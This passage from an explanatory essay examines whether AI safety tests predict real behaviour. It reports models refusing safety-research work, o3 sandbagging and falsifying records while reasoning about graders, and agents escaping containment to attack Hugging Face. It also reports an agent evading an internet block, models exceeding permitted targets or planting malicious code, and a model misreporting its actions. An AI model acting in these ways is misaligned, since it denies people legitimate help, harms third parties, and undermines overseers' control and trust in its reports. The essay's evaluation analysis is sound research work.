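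The tests also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 then refused twice during the researchers' real work, once when someone asked it to format text that described the test scenarios. Two cases are too few to confirm a rate, but they show that the refusals also happen outside the tests.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

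A model that recognises every test may still behave the same way in all of them, and its results would then be as informative as if it had recognised none. The distortion depends on both recognition and its effect:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − *pd*)

Here *p* is the share of tests the model recognises, and *d* is the share of its misbehaviour that recognition prevents. If the model recognises every test but behaves no differently (*p* = 1, *d* = 0), the measured rate is correct. If recognition makes it behave worse, *d* is negative and the measured rate is too high. The formula assumes that, without recognition, the model would have misbehaved as often on the recognised tests as on the others.

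Researchers have measured *p* much more often than *d*. The best evidence on *d* here concerns OpenAI's o3 model. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, reports that o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. Earlier experiments had found that this awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved. During one stage of o3's training, such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% of runs on alignment tests, although that stage did not train the model on such tests.

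The post uses the broader term *metagaming* for reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model, whether or not the model believes it is in a test. Metagaming was not consistently associated with better or worse behaviour. In one scenario, a high score on a knowledge test would stop the developer from deploying the model. Between that stage of training and release, o3's metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and its misbehaviour, such as answering badly on purpose, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In another scenario, which gave o3 a reason to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%.

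The second result would be reassuring if o3 had stopped reasoning about graders, but the researchers don't know whether it had only stopped writing about them. If so, low rates of stated awareness would be a poor measure of *p*.

Williams and colleagues had another model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and judge how much thoughts about testing influenced its decisions. On a scale from 0 to 4, the scores averaged 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in real conversations. Scores for metagaming, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 50.5 in the scheming tests and 0.08 in real conversations. This suggests that thoughts about testing had a substantial effect on the model's decisions in the tests and almost no effect in ordinary use. But a judgement based on written reasoning is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes whether the model believes it is being tested while keeping the task the same.

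Awareness of being tested may also make models look worse than they are, although people usually fear the opposite. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes a later OpenAI study in which models that metagame more obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases. The real and test cases may have differed in other ways, so awareness is not the only possible explanation.

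The problem is probably growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, as stating that GPT-6.2 Astra gave more indications of recognising tests than the earlier GPT-6 Astra did. The newer model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment meant to contain them, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that more than 1,000 agents were involved. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had been taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. They seemed to be trying mainly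 to find out how it was scored.

Neither study above had forecast anything like this break-in. None of the 20 categories in the deployment simulation covers breaking into another organisation's computers, and replaying single replies cannot show what happens when hundreds of agents work together. Souly and colleagues had tested different models, and for sabotage of safety research. The break-in was outside both studies' domains of validity, so it doesn't show that either method predicts badly within its domain.

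The March post on metagaming had given a more general warning. It reported that o3, during training, reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded and sometimes searched its surroundings for a grader. The post did not indicate how often models would look for a grader on a large scale, or that agents would attack another company to find it.

The harm happened during a test, so even an accurate forecast of behaviour after release would have come too late to prevent it. The same applies to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a block on internet access and used a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Developers of very capable models need forecasts of behaviour during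 training and testing as well as after release.

#### Two tests that disagree

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the targets it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

The UK AI Security Institute ranked the same two models in the opposite order. It tested whether they would carry out an unauthorised *supply-chain attack*, which means planting malicious code in software that other people use. In a simulation without OpenAI's standard safeguards, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and did it anyway.

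One possible reason is that completing an attack depends on a model's skill as well as how often it tries. Suppose Sol attempted an attack in 40% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those attempts, while Astra attempted one in 35% of runs and succeeded in 85% of those attempts. Sol would complete an attack in 6% of runs and Astra in about 30%, even though Astra tried slightly less often. The scenarios also differed, and OpenAI designed its test around an incident it already knew about. The institute adds that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation.

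A developer that had run only one of these tests could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was safer. Records of how often each model exceeds its permissions in real work, on tasks of similar difficulty, would help show which test better predicts their behavior.

### A model that never produced an outcome

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking and did not always report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects. Free Press Journal reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations.

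Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was a reasonable response to those results, but it means that nobody will learn whether the tests were right. The model might have deceived many users, in which case the tests prevented real harm, or it might have behaved much like its predecessor, in which case they kept a useful product from being released. The same problem arises when a drug fails in mice and never reaches patients. Any correlation calculated from the released models will therefore suffer from range restriction, because it excludes models withheld for poor test results.

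Related models can fill only part of the gap. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a smaller model from the same series. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI found Terra more likely than the previous Terra model to stay within its task and to be honest about its limitations. These are the areas where GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, so good behaviour by Terra in real use would reveal little about whether OpenAI was right to hold Astra back.

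OpenAI could have GPT-6.1 Astra replay users' conversations with released models. This would show whether the problems also appear in ordinary chats, which might help design the next round of tests. But the result would be another forecast, because Astra has no real users.
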